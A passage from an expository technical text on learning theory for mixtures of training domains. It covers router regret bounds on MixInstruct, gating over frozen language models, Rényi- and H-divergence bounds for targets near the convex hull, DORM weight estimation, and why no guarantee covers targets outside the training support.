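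The theorem requires W to be convex and to contain the distribution-weighted rule for every set of weights λ. This rule gives expert i the probability λ_iD_i(x)/D_λ(x), with each D_i estimated from the sampled prompts. When the rule's score is averaged over the mixture with weights λ, D_λ(x) cancels, as in the known-mixture result from 2008. The average is therefore Σλ_iV_{D_i}(π_i), the same as policy B's score. So for any mixture there is a router that matches policy B, and the minimax theorem then gives one router that matches it on all mixtures. The 2008 proof needed Brouwer's theorem to get a single set of weights z, but here the router can be an average of several rules because W is convex.

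Without the condition, the bound has another term, the smallest worst-case gap to policy B that any router in W can achieve. For example, suppose two tasks have different prompts, and each expert scores 1 on its own task and 0 on the other. If W contains only routers that ignore the prompt, this gap is 1/2, no matter how many training prompts there are.

The condition also requires W to be a rich class, which makes C large. Two datasets rarely share a prompt, so the estimated rule sends every training prompt to the expert for its dataset, and W must contain routers that can identify the dataset of every training prompt. If W contains only the rules based on the true distributions, the bound still holds with an additional term of order √(k log(1/δ)/min n_i).

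For an infinite class, log |W| stands for the metric entropy, which typically grows with the number of parameters in a neural network. Dann and colleagues' router is a network with about two billion parameters, so by this measure the bound would need billions of scored prompts to be informative. The bound is more useful as evidence that the training objective is sensible than as a limit on this router's regret.

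Dann and colleagues presented a later version, *Principled Model Routing for Unknown Mixtures of Source Domains*, at NeurIPS in 2025. Its guarantee has the same form, an average of the experts' regrets plus a term that shrinks with more data.

### The MixInstruct test

MixInstruct is a benchmark with five datasets and answers from eleven open-source language models. In the 2024 paper, each dataset served as a task, and its expert was the model with the highest average BLEU score, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. The router started from Gemma 2B, a pretrained language model. Dann and colleagues compared training with adaptive task weights to the same training with equal, fixed weights.

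They also tried two losses for the router. The linear loss improves the expected score directly. The log loss trains the router as a classifier that predicts either the highest-scoring expert (policy A) or the prompt's task (policy B). The regrets on the worst task, averaged over five runs, were:

| Regret measured against | Task weights | Log loss, trained with A | Log loss, trained with B | Linear loss, trained with A | Linear loss, trained with B |
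|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | Fixed | 2.70 | 7.90 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Policy A | Adaptive | 2.37 | 7.84 | 4.28 | 7.09 |
| Policy B | Fixed | −0.06 | 0.58 | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| Policy B | Adaptive | −0.39 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 1.08 |

Adaptive weights always lowered the regret against the policy used in training. But with the linear loss and policy B, the highest regret against policy A, which picks the best expert for each prompt, rose from 4.60 to 7.09. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns policy B here. The difference between the two policies' scores is fixed on each task, so the increase of 2.49 means that the router's score fell by at least that much on some task. The router still finished within 1.08 points of that task's own expert, so it had previously been at least 1.4 points ahead. When trained against policy B, the router lost this lead but improved on other tasks.

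The log loss with policy A did best by both measures. Its highest regret against B was −0.39, so the router outscored the task's own expert on all five tasks, presumably because other experts are better on some prompts. Adaptive weights improved the result by only 0.33 points, much less than the choice of loss and policy did.

### Gates over whole texts

Cortes and colleagues study a harder version in which the combination must itself be a probability model of text. There are k frozen models, and π_i(x) is the probability that model i gives to the complete text x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from domain i to its model is at most ε_i. A *gate* assigns weights g(i|x) that add up to 1 for each text, and the combined model is

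$$\pi_g(x)=\sum_ig(i|x)\,\pi_i(x).$$

These combined probabilities must also add up to 1 over all texts, which rules out using the matching model for each text. Suppose two domains have no texts in common and each model is perfect. A gate that gives the matching model full weight on every text would give each domain's texts a total probability of 1, so the total over all texts would be 2. A router avoids this problem because the user supplies the prompt, so only the answer needs a probability.

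A *constant* gate uses the same weights w_i for every text. If the domains and their models don't overlap, its divergence from domain i is ε_i − log w_i. If the highest of these is δ, then every w_i is at least e^{ε_i−δ}. The weights add up to 1, so

$$\delta\ge\log\sum_ie^{\varepsilon_i}.$$

For three perfect models this is log 3, or about 1.10 with natural logarithms. No distribution of any kind can do better when the models are perfect, because its total probability has to be shared among the domains. Cortes and colleagues, however, present the result as a barrier that input-dependent gates can overcome.

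Input-dependent gates can help by correcting the models' errors. If every ε_i is 0.1, a constant gate can't get below log 3 + 0.1 ≈ 1.20. A gate that gives model i the weight D_i(x)/(3π_i(x)) on the texts of domain i reaches log 3, if no text is more than three times as probable in its domain as under that domain's model.

The existence theorem states that some gate g* satisfies, for every mixture,

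$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_{g^*})\le\log\sum_ie^{\varepsilon_i}-H-J_\lambda.$$

The overlap term H measures how uncertain it is which model a text came from. It is zero if the models don't overlap and log k if they are identical. The diversity term J_λ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average divergence from each domain to the mixture:

$$J_\lambda=\sum_i\lambda_iD_{\mathrm{KL}}(D_i\,\|\,D_\lambda).$$

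For three disjoint domains with perfect models, the bound is 0 on the equal mixture, about 0.46 when the weights are 80%, 10% and 10%, and log 3 on a single domain. Cortes and colleagues sometimes summarize the theorem as guaranteeing a worst-case divergence of at most the largest ε_i, but in this example that is true only of the equal mixture.

The proof obtains the bound by comparing g* with a constant gate whose weights are proportional to e^{ε_i}. When the domains and models are disjoint, that constant gate satisfies the same bound. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a text-dependent gate improves the guarantee in this case.

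### Gating compared with retraining

Cortes and colleagues also argue that a gated model has a provable advantage over one model retrained on all the data. The argument uses an identity that holds for any model π:

$$\sum_i\lambda_iD_{\mathrm{KL}}(D_i\,\|\,\pi)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D_\lambda\,\|\,\pi)+J_\lambda.$$

The left side is the average divergence from the individual domains, which is at least J_λ even for a model that fits the mixture perfectly. Cortes and colleagues describe this as interference that a single retrained model can't avoid. They conclude that the gated model is guaranteed to outperform the retrained model on any mixture where the largest ε_i is below J_λ.

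The comparison measures the retrained model by its average divergence from the individual domains, but the gated model by its divergence from the mixture. The gated model is also a single distribution over texts, so the identity applies to it too. With two disjoint domains in equal proportions, a perfect retrained model and a gate over two perfect experts are the same distribution. Both have a divergence of 0 from the mixture and an average divergence of log 2 from the domains. No distribution can have a lower average, and every distribution has a divergence of at least log 2 from at least one of the two domains.

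On any given mixture, J_λ is the same for both models, so it cancels from the difference between them. A related theorem shows that the retrained model's divergence from the mixture is at least Σλ_iε_i − J_λ. This lower bound falls as the domains become more different and is negative when J_λ exceeds the experts' average error, so it can't establish an advantage for gating on diverse domains.

A single network of limited size, trained for a limited time, may still fit the mixture worse than several separate networks do. A gate over those networks could then have a lower loss, but only experiments can settle whether it does. The gate also has practical benefits, since adding a domain doesn't require retraining the existing models.

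Another proposed advantage is that a small gate needs fewer examples than a large model. The corresponding generalization bound contains a factor e^M, where M is at least the negative log-probability of any text under any expert. In the experiments, the texts had 128 tokens (words or parts of words) and the average loss was about 5 per token, so M is at least about 640 and e^M exceeds 10^277. The bound is too large to be useful at this length, but a small gate may still need less data in practice.

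### Tests on Wikipedia, code and web text

Cortes and colleagues trained three small models, one each on Wikipedia, source code and educational web pages. Together with the gate, the models had about 20 million parameters. They compared this gated model with a retrained model of the same total size and with a *mixture of experts*, a single network with specialized parts and an internal router, trained from scratch. Over five runs with different starting parameters, the average loss per token on the equal mixture was 4.994 for the gated model, 5.080 for the mixture of experts and 5.133 for the retrained model.

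The advantage of 0.139 over the retrained model is too large for the Jensen–Shannon term to explain. With three domains, that term is at most log 3 per text, or 0.009 per token. A gate whose probabilities add up to more than 1 can't explain it either, because their total is at most 3, which limits the gain to the same log 3 per text. So the separate models probably fit these data better. The networks' shapes could be part of the reason, since the retrained model had three narrower layers and each expert had two wider ones.

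The advantage persisted at a larger scale. Three experts with about 1.6 billion parameters each, combined by a gate with 2.5 million, had a loss of 4.734, compared with 4.829 for a retrained model with 4.9 billion. These losses correspond to perplexities of 114 and 125, which are high for models of this size and suggest that training was short. The gap might shrink or disappear with much more training.

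In an artificial test, one domain contained sequences that count up and the other contained sequences that count down. When neither domain made up more than 70% of the test mixture, the gate outperformed even networks retrained for that exact mixture. Cortes and colleagues attribute this to the domains' contradictory rules, but a single model can follow both rules, because two consecutive numbers are enough to tell which one applies. No model can outperform a perfect model of the mixture on that mixture, so the retrained networks, which were tiny and had only one layer, must have been imperfect.

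The small gated model also had a lower loss than the retrained one, by 0.098 to 0.181, on all seven mixtures of Wikipedia, code and web text that Cortes and colleagues tried. The reported losses are inconsistent, though. A fixed model's loss on a mixture is the average of its losses on the domains, weighted by their proportions. The mixtures (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) and (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) average to the equal mixture, so the retrained model's losses of 5.298 and 5.279 on those two imply a loss of about 5.289 on the equal mixture, but the reported loss is 5.133. The gated model's losses have a similar discrepancy, about as large as its advantage over the retrained model, and the variation between runs is too small to explain it. Something other than the proportions probably changed between the tests, so they are weak evidence of robustness to new mixtures.

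The gate needs a complete text to set the weights, so it can't directly generate text one token at a time. Cortes and colleagues therefore trained a router to imitate the gate using only the text so far. The router did almost as well as the gate on the counting task.

### Prompts from none of the tasks

Both guarantees cover only mixtures of the training domains. Suppose the pool has experts for translation and summarization, and a user asks for a summary in another language. If neither task included such prompts, the regret bound doesn't apply to them. The distribution-weighted rule is undefined (0/0) on these prompts, but a neural router still outputs probabilities that add up to 1, so one of the experts will answer. The router may choose badly even if another model in the pool could write the summary.

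Cortes and colleagues give a similar example, with one model trained on texts about cats and another on texts about dogs. Neither model has learned to compare the two animals, and a gate can only reweight what the models have learned. Cortes and colleagues expect retraining to do better here, because shuffling the data together might add comparisons. But mixing two sets of texts doesn't create new ones, so retraining has this advantage only if someone collects the comparisons.

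The gate's existence theorem is even stricter, because it covers only the texts in the training data and assigns all of the probability to them. The divergence from a domain that contains any other text is therefore infinite. The generalization bound extends the result to new texts, but only from the same domains. The tests on MixInstruct and on Wikipedia, code and web text used the same domains for training and testing, so they don't show how a router or gate performs on a new kind of task.

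## Targets close to a mixture of the training domains

Few real targets are exact mixtures of the training domains. A website that sells only books and films is outside their convex hull if its customers write slightly longer reviews than those in the training data. Such a small difference should increase the error only slightly. Several theorems make this precise by adding a penalty that grows with the distance from the target to the nearest mixture.

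### A bound based on the density ratio

Under shared labelling, the risk on a target T is at most the risk on a mixture times d_∞, the largest ratio of the target's density to the mixture's. A single input that is very rare in training can make d_∞ enormous, and the bound very loose, even if that input hardly ever occurs in the target. Mansour and colleagues proved a version that uses d_α, for any α above 1, in their paper on the Rényi divergence. A smaller α makes d_α less sensitive to such inputs.

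Write L(x) for the predictor's loss at input x and M for the largest possible loss. The proof splits each term of the target risk into two factors and applies Hölder's inequality, a generalization of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\begin{aligned}
R_T(h)&=\sum_x\frac{T(x)}{D_\lambda(x)^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}}\cdot D_\lambda(x)^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}L(x)\\
&\le\left[\sum_x\frac{T(x)^\alpha}{D_\lambda(x)^{\alpha-1}}\right]^{\frac1\alpha}\left[\sum_xD_\lambda(x)\,L(x)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}}\right]^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}.
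\end{aligned}$$

The first bracket, with its exponent, equals d_α(T‖D_λ) to the power (α−1)/α. In the second, L^{α/(α−1)} is L times L^{1/(α−1)}, and the latter is at most M^{1/(α−1)}. What remains is the risk on the mixture, so

$$R_T(h)\le\big[d_\alpha(T\,\|\,D_\lambda)\,R_{D_\lambda}(h)\big]^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}M^{\frac1\alpha}.$$

A predictor with risk at most ε on every training domain also has risk at most ε on every mixture, by the averaging identity. We can therefore pick the mixture nearest to the target after training has finished. If d_α(T‖𝒟) is the smallest divergence from T to any mixture, then

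$$R_T(h)\le\big[d_\alpha(T\,\|\,\mathcal D)\,\varepsilon\big]^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}M^{\frac1\alpha}.$$

This result applies to a predictor from worst-case training and, with ε + δ in place of ε, to the distribution-weighted combination that uses the weights from the 2008 theorem. Neither predictor depends on the target. A learner who knows the target's input distribution can use the weights of the nearest mixture instead of searching for robust ones.

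With a finite α, the exponent is below 1, which loosens the bound. At α = 2 the bound is a square root, so with ε = 1% and M = 1 it is 10% even for a target that is an exact mixture. A larger α brings the exponent closer to 1 but also raises d_α. The bound holds for every α, so one can use whichever gives the lowest value.

### A target that nearly reaches the bound

With ε = 1%, M = 1, α = 2 and d_2 = 4, the bound is √0.04 = 20%. Mansour and colleagues constructed a target that comes close to it. They take the inputs on which the predictor is wrong, which make up 1% of training, and multiply their probability by

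$$r=\left[\frac{d_\alpha^{\,\alpha-1}-1}{\varepsilon}\right]^{\frac1\alpha}=\sqrt{\frac{3}{0.01}}\approx17.3.$$

The probabilities of all other inputs are then scaled down so that the total stays 1. The predictor's error rate on this target is 17.3%. The target's d_2 is about 3.7, slightly below the limit of 4. Increasing r until d_2 is exactly 4 raises the error rate to 18.2%, the highest the predictor can have on any target at that distance under the 0–1 loss.

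In the construction, all training domains are identical and so are their predictors, so no sensible way of combining the predictors would help. A much better guarantee would have to use more information than ε and the divergence. However, the target in the construction overrepresents exactly the inputs on which the predictor fails. A real target at the same distance might instead overrepresent inputs that the predictor gets right, and then the predictor's risk on that target would be below 1%.

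For targets close to the hull, the bound at α = 2 is much looser. With d_2 = 1.1, the bound is 10.5%, but the largest possible error rate is 4.1%.

### Three targets on a line

The two normal training domains from earlier, N(0, 1) and N(1, 1), show how quickly the guarantee weakens. Suppose that the labelling is shared and that a predictor has an error rate of 1% on each of them. The table gives the bound for three targets, along with the highest error rate that any such predictor could have:

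| Target | Bound at α = 2 | Best bound over all α | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0.5, 1) | 10.1% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| N(2, 1) | 16.5% | 12.6% | 9.2% |
| N(4, 1) | above 100% | 99.9% | 75% |

For N(0.5, 1), the nearest mixture is the equal one. The density ratio is

$$\frac{T(x)}{D_\lambda(x)}=\frac{e^{1/8}}{\cosh\big((x-0.5)/2\big)},$$

which peaks at e^{1/8} ≈ 1.133 when x = 0.5. The error rate is therefore at most 1.13%. A predictor that is wrong only between about 0.486 and 0.514 reaches this limit. So a target can lie outside the hull at almost no cost.

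For N(2, 1), the nearest mixture is simply N(1, 1). The divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 and means Δ apart is d_α = e^{αΔ²/2}, so d_2 = e and the bound at α = 2 is √0.0272 ≈ 16.5%. The best choice is α ≈ 3.03. In general, the best bound for such a target is

$$\exp\left[-\Big(\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}-\Delta/\sqrt2\Big)^2\right],$$

as long as the expression in round brackets is positive. With ε = 1%, it reaches 100% when the target's mean is 3.03 above the nearest training mean. N(4, 1) is 3 above it, so the bound has essentially nothing to offer. This isn't only a weakness of the proof. A predictor that is wrong on every input above 3.33 has an error rate of 1% on N(1, 1), less than that on N(0, 1), and 75% on N(4, 1). To get the bound for N(4, 1) down to 10%, the training error would have to be below about two in a million.

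The target's spread matters as well as its position. A target with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 2 is centred between the training domains, but its d_2 is infinite because its tails are much heavier than theirs. The highest possible error rate on this target is 15.5%, well above that for N(2, 1).

### Tests on reviews outside the hull

Mansour and colleagues tested the distribution-weighted combination on targets that were not mixtures of the training domains. One test used the four clusters of points described earlier. Each training domain consists of three clusters in equal parts, and the target consists of all four in equal parts. No mixture matches the target, because the second and fourth clusters together make up a third of every mixture but half of the target. The equal mixture comes close, though. Those two clusters each make up 1/6 of it and 1/4 of the target, so the ratio of the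 target's density to the mixture's never exceeds 1.5.

They repeated this on 100 random datasets with 5,000 points per distribution and varied the weights in the combination. When plotted against the weights, the squared error had the same shape as the Rényi divergence between the target and the mixture with those weights. This supports choosing the weights by the divergence alone when the target's inputs are known, since the divergence can be computed without labels.

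A second test had the same structure but used Amazon reviews. Both training domains contained reviews of electronics and kitchen goods. One also included reviews of DVDs and the other reviews of books, and the target contained all four categories in equal proportions. The combination clearly improved on the two predictors, although both were already fairly good.

In the last and harder test, two predictors each learned from 1,000 reviews of a single category, and the target was an equal mixture of two other categories. The distribution-weighted combination could do significantly better than either predictor. But this comparison didn't include an average with fixed weights, so some of the gain may come from averaging two imperfect predictors and not from the distribution weights.

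### When the target labels inputs differently

The same paper relaxes shared labelling. Suppose that training domain i has its own labelling function f_i, and that f_i differs from the target's labelling by at most δ on average, *measured on target inputs*. If the loss satisfies the triangle inequality and is convex in both arguments, the distribution-weighted combination for the nearest mixture has risk at most

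$$\big[d_\alpha(T\,\|\,\mathcal D)\,\varepsilon\big]^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}M^{\frac1\alpha}+k\delta.$$

Disagreement between the labelling functions does no harm on inputs that never occur in the target domain. For example, it doesn't matter how film reviewers use "I was asleep within ten minutes" if nobody on the new website writes that sentence.

The factor k can be necessary. Suppose the target splits into k parts, each of which looks exactly like one training domain, and each f_i is wrong only on its own part. In each part, the combination then follows the one function that is wrong there, so the k errors of size δ add up. Since δ depends on the target's labels, a learner without any of them has to assume a value for it.

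### Adding the distance to the risk

A second family of bounds adds a penalty instead of multiplying. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, used the H-divergence for this. Let D_π be the mixture nearest to the target, with weights π_i, and let the predictor's output and the labels lie between 0 and 1. Their bound is

$$R_T(h)\le\sum_i\pi_iR_{D_i}(h)+\gamma+\kappa+\min\big\{\mathbb E_{D_\pi}|f_\pi-f_T|,\;\mathbb E_T|f_\pi-f_T|\big\}.$$

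Here γ is the divergence between the target and D_π, and κ is the largest divergence between any two training domains. The last term compares the target's labelling function f_T with f_π(x) = Σπ_i f_i(x), a weighted average of the training domains' labelling functions. Both divergences are defined using the sets of inputs on which two predictors in H differ by more than some threshold.

The theorem requires the labelling functions to belong to H, a condition the paper doesn't state. If H contained only one predictor, no two predictors in H could differ, so γ and κ would be zero for any domains. Under shared labelling, the bound would then limit the predictor's risk on every target to its average training risk, which is false.

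For a target inside the hull, γ is zero. Under shared labelling, the labelling term is also zero, and Albuquerque and colleagues' corollary bounds the risk by Σπ_iR_{D_i}(h) + κ. But by the averaging identity, the risk is exactly Σπ_iR_{D_i}(h), so κ is unnecessary. It can also make the bound useless. If a classifier in the class can perfectly separate book reviews from film reviews, κ is 2 and the bound is above 100%, even when the true risk is 7.6%.

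Under shared labelling, κ is also unnecessary for targets outside the hull. The proof starts with the risk on the nearest mixture plus γ, which already bounds the target risk. κ enters when the proof then replaces the distance to the mixture with the average distance to the individual training domains.

With conflicting labels, κ does have a function, because f_π is not the mixture's true labelling. An example from a mixture is more likely to come from a domain in which its input is common, so the true label probability is

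$$\sum_i\frac{\pi_iD_i(x)}{D_\pi(x)}\,f_i(x),$$

with the same weights as in the distribution-weighted combination. Zhan, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Adaptation Optimized for Robustness in Mixture Populations*, state this as a proposition, and Mansour and colleagues already used the same function in their proof for differing labels.

The difference can be large. Suppose input a makes up 90% of one domain and 10% of another, and input b makes up the rest of each. The first domain labels everything 0 and the second labels everything 1. A predictor that outputs 0 on a and 1 on b has a risk of 0.1 on each domain and on their equal mixture. In that mixture, a has label 1 with probability 0.1 and b with probability 0.9, while f_π is 0.5 for both. The labelling term is then 0.4, although it should be zero because the target is an exact mixture. Adding the risk of 0.1 and κ = 1.6 gives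 a bound of 2.1.

However, dropping κ while keeping f_π would be wrong. If a target has the same inputs but random coin flips as labels, the labelling term is zero but the predictor's risk is 0.5, not 0.1, and κ accounts for the difference. With the density-weighted labelling, the bound needs only the average training risk, γ and the labelling term, and it equals the true risk on an exact mixture.

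Even this corrected bound can be much weaker than the one based on the density ratio. For threshold classifiers and the target N(2, 1), γ is about 0.77, so the additive bound is 78%, compared with 12.6% for the best multiplicative bound. The additive bound's advantage is that γ stays finite, and may be small, when the density ratio is infinite.

### Making the training domains look alike

Albuquerque and colleagues derived a training method from their bound. A neural network, the encoder, turns each input into a list of features. For each training domain, they train another network to distinguish that domain's features from those of the other domains. They train the encoder to make these distinctions harder while keeping the features useful for the task. This lowers κ. Since the bound doesn't need κ under shared labelling, lowering κ improves the guarantee only if it also lowers γ or the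 training risk.

Training an encoder to remove differences in style between the training domains may also bring an unseen domain closer to them. One experiment used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. It held out one style at a time and estimated how easily a classifier could separate that style from each of the others. In most cases, the held-out style was harder to separate after this training than after ordinary training. The proposed explanation is that an encoder that has learned to remove the style of the training images also removes some of a new style.

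They also tested the method on a task where shared labelling probably fails: classifying a person's emotional state as positive, neutral or negative from brain-wave recordings, with each of 15 people treated as a domain. Average accuracy on people absent from training was 55.8%, compared with 52.0% for ordinary training. The method can therefore help in practice, but the bound doesn't explain this improvement.

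The value of κ does not determine the value of γ. If both training domains are N(0, 1), κ is zero, but γ is about 1.9 for the target N(4, 1) and threshold classifiers. If the target is an exact mixture of two training domains that have no inputs in common, κ is 2 and γ is 0. An encoder that gives every input the same features makes both zero, but then no classifier can do better than a constant prediction.

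Adding training domains is a more direct way to reduce γ, because the hull never shrinks and so the nearest mixture never gets farther from the target. The choice of domain matters a great deal, though. Albuquerque and colleagues used four collections of photographs, with Caltech-101 as the target. Ordinary training on LabelMe and SUN reached 84.7% accuracy, and adding VOC2007 raised this to 97.9%. Part of the gain may come from having more images. But training on only VOC2007 and LabelMe gave 98.8%, so adding SUN to those two did not help.

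### Versions from 2026

Later bounds take more account of how often each label occurs. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (Cao, Liu and Chen, 2026) gives the example of one hospital where pneumonia is common and another where most patients have an enlarged heart. Forcing the two hospitals' features to look alike could match pneumonia in one with enlarged hearts in the other.

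Their bound compares the target with the nearest mixture of joint distributions over inputs and labels. It has separate terms for differences in the inputs, differences in the label probabilities, and the share of examples close to the decision boundary. But it also contains the largest pairwise divergences, and it averages the training domains' label probabilities with constant weights. The bound can therefore be far above the risk on an exact mixture, where the averaging identity gives that risk directly.

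Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, leave out the pairwise term. For any mixture weights π,

$$R_T(h)\le\sum_i\pi_iR_{D_i}(h)+L_\ell\,W_1(T,D_\pi).$$

W_1 is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant L_ℓ limits how fast the loss can change as the features change, which rules out the 0–1 loss. In the normal example, W_1 from the nearest training domain is 1 for N(2, 1) and 3 for N(4, 1). If the loss changes by at most 0.05 per unit, the bounds are 6% and 16%. The bound for N(4, 1) is far lower than the Rényi bound because the limit on how fast the loss changes excludes a predictor that is suddenly wrong on everything above 3.33.

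They also separate a change in label frequencies from a change in what each class looks like. If q_T(c) and q_π(c) are the shares of class c in the target and the mixture, the penalty for the frequencies is

$$\sum_c|q_T(c)-q_\pi(c)|\,R_{\pi,c}(h),$$

where R_{π,c} is the risk on class c in the mixture. For example, suppose a classifier misses 20% of sick patients and raises a false alarm for 2% of healthy ones. If 10% of the mixture's patients are sick, its risk is 3.8%. If 40% of the target's patients are sick and each class looks the same as before, the bound is 10.4% and the true risk is 9.2%. This penalty shrinks as the classifier improves on each class, so a classifier that is good on rare classes loses little when they become common.

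The penalty for changed appearance is harder to control. Yeom and colleagues bound it by the sum of a training loss, the scatter of the features, and the diameter of the feature space. But the diameter alone is already a bound, because the Wasserstein distance between two distributions cannot exceed it. The other two terms are not negative, so training cannot make the sum smaller than this known bound. The inequality is correct, but it gives no evidence that minimizing the loss brings an unseen target closer.

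### Estimating the distance from unlabelled data

γ and d_α(T‖𝒟) both depend on the target, so training data alone can't determine them. One can hold out a training domain and measure its distance from mixtures of the others, but this helps with a future target only if the target resembles the training domains in this respect. Unlabelled inputs from the target are much more useful.

Three inputs a, b and c make up 80%, 10% and 10% of one training domain and 10%, 80% and 10% of another. If they make up 31%, 59% and 10% of a large target sample, a mixture of the training domains with weights 0.3 and 0.7 matches it exactly. If they make up 35%, 35% and 30%, no mixture matches, because c makes up 10% of every mixture. The nearest mixture weights the two domains equally, and the largest ratio of target density to mixture density is 0.3/0.1 = 3. If all the domains share the same labelling, a predictor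 with 1% risk on each training domain therefore has at most 3% risk on this target.

Counting works only with few possible inputs. For realistic data, Zhan and colleagues use a method called DORM. It chooses the mixture weights under which the target's inputs x_1, …, x_N are most probable:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\log\sum_i\pi_i\,r_i(x_j),\qquad r_i(x)=\frac{D_i(x)}{D_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}.$$

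The method estimates the mixture of training domains with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target. The reference distribution D_ref can be the pooled training data, and a classifier that separates domain i from the pool then gives the density ratio r_i without density estimation. The target sample can be fairly small because it determines only one weight per training domain. Under certain assumptions, the error in the resulting input-dependent weights is of order k/√N, plus k times the error in the density ratios.

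Fitting the weights doesn't by itself show how good the fit is. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that severe misfit of the inputs would make their method inaccurate, and that their framework can't detect it. Because the target's inputs are available, one can check the fit separately by reweighting the training inputs by π̂ and training a classifier to tell them from target inputs. This estimates the H-divergence for the classifier's class. If the classifier succeeds easily, the target is far from the fitted mixture. If it fails, some other classifier might still succeed, and rare inputs with very high density ratios may be missing from the sample. So γ can be measured only for a limited class of classifiers, and d_∞ can't be measured in general.

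### The part that only labels can reveal

Even when a mixture of the training domains matches the target's inputs perfectly, it does not determine the target's labels. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, therefore keep the target's observed inputs and guard against the worst-case average of the training domains' label probabilities. For regression, their solution is the weighted average of the domains' prediction functions with the smallest mean square on the target's inputs. If two domains imply opposite effects, this average may be zero everywhere, which is safe but not very informative.

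The set of possible targets uses constant weights, so it can leave out an exact mixture of the training domains. In the example, two domains have opposite labels and contain a and b in different shares. Every constant-weight average gives a and b the same label probability, but the true mixture gives a 0.1 and b 0.9.

DORM starts from the density-weighted probabilities instead, but allows a fraction s of the target's label probabilities to come from any constant-weight average of the training domains. It chooses the linear model that does best in the worst case for s up to a limit s_max. At s_max = 0 it relies entirely on the mixture assumption, and at s_max = 1 it is as cautious as the method of Wang, Bühlmann and Guo. The limit can be chosen using a few labelled target examples. In simulations with 20 labels and a true s of 0.2, where the labels followed the form that the method assumes,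 more than 80% of the chosen limits fell between 0.1 and 0.3. When the misfit can take any form, Zhan and colleagues' bound on the error of the model's coefficients grows in proportion to the misfit's share.

DORM was tested on medical records and genetic data from the UK Biobank and Mass General Brigham, a hospital system. The task was to predict HDL cholesterol levels from 27 genetic variants. The training domains were White, African and Asian women and men, and the targets were smaller groups, such as people of mixed or unknown ancestry, with 50 labelled examples each. All the models predicted very little, but DORM had a consistent advantage. It explained 3.1% of the variance in the UK Biobank and 2.0% at Mass General Brigham, compared with 0.5% and 0.2% for the fully cautious version. Several methods that relied on the 50 labels did worse than predicting the mean.

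People of mixed ancestry are also an awkward case for the theory, because they can be a blend of two populations rather than a mixture. If everyone in one population carries two copies of a variant and nobody in another carries any, a child with one parent from each has exactly one copy, a genotype found in neither population.

Xiong, Guo and Cai (2026), in *Guided Uncertainty-Aware Robust Domain Transfer*, use a small labelled target sample more directly. They fit a rough linear model to it, then take a weighted average of this model and the training domains' models, choosing the weights to keep the average close to the rough model and its sampling error low. The training domains can be useful together even if each is far from the target. The method uses a large unlabelled sample to estimate what each domain's model would be on the target's inputs. Xiong and colleagues applied it to predicting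 disease activity in rheumatoid arthritis from over a decade of records. With few labelled records per year, it stayed accurate over several years, while models fitted only to the target's labels deteriorated sharply.

If labelled target examples are available, testing the model on them may give a tighter guarantee than any bound based on distance between domains. With 200 target examples not used in training, Hoeffding's inequality implies, at 95% confidence, that the true error rate is at most 8.7 points above the measured one. For N(4, 1), this would be far more informative than the Rényi bound, and it doesn't require the target to share the training domains' labelling or lie close to their hull.

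## Why no guarantee covers every target outside the mixtures

The bounds for targets near the hull weaken with distance from it, and they are useless for N(4, 1), even though that target shares its support with the training domains. If a target contains inputs that no training domain can produce, no learner can guarantee anything about those inputs without further assumptions.

### Two labellings with the same training data

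Suppose the task at the earlier hospitals for five-year-olds and sixty-year-olds is to predict from a patient's age whether a drug will work. In the training data, the drug works for all of the five-year-olds and none of the sixty-year-olds. The true rule could be that it works for everyone under 40, or only for people under 20. At a new hospital, 30% of the patients are thirty and the rest are five or sixty. A predictor that answers "works" for the thirty-year-olds has a risk of 0 under the first rule and 30% under the second. Answering "doesn't work" reverses these risks, and tossing a coin gives 15% under both rules. Nobody can guarantee a risk below 15%, because both rules produce the same training data.

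In general, let S be the set of inputs that at least one training domain can produce, and let the target T give probability q to inputs outside S. Let f and g be two labellings that agree on S and disagree everywhere else. The learner receives the same data under both, so it outputs the same predictor h. If there are two possible labels, h is wrong under exactly one of the labellings at each input outside S. Hence

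$$R_T^f(h)+R_T^g(h)\ge q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \max\{R_T^f(h),R_T^g(h)\}\ge\frac q2.$$

The same holds for the expected risk of a randomized learner. With K labels and no restriction on the labelling, the limit rises to (1 − 1/K)q, or about 97% of q for the 31 object classes in the Office dataset.

The argument has four premises:

- The learner has no labels from the target.
- The target produces some inputs that the training domains can't.
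- Two labellings are possible that agree on the training support and disagree outside it.
- The guarantee must cover this particular target, whichever labelling is true.

Larger samples and better algorithms would not remove this limit. Assuming that all the hospitals share one labelling rule doesn't help either, because they already do in each case. From unlabelled target data, the learner could find out only how many patients are thirty.

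Any guarantee for such a target has to deny at least one of the premises:

| Way out | Premise it denies |
|---|---|
| Label some examples from the target | The learner has no target labels |
| Add training domains that contain the missing inputs, or exclude targets that need them | The target produces inputs that the training domains can't |
| Assume that the labelling follows a known formula, or depends only on causes that training has covered | Two possible labellings agree on the support and disagree outside it |
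| Promise good results only on most randomly drawn domains | The guarantee must cover this particular target |

### Why a small class of rules is not enough

Restricting the labelling to a simple class can give a guarantee in ordinary learning theory, but it is not enough here. Both rules for the drug are thresholds on age, a class with VC dimension 1. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem can arise for any class of more than two labellings if there are infinitely many possible inputs.

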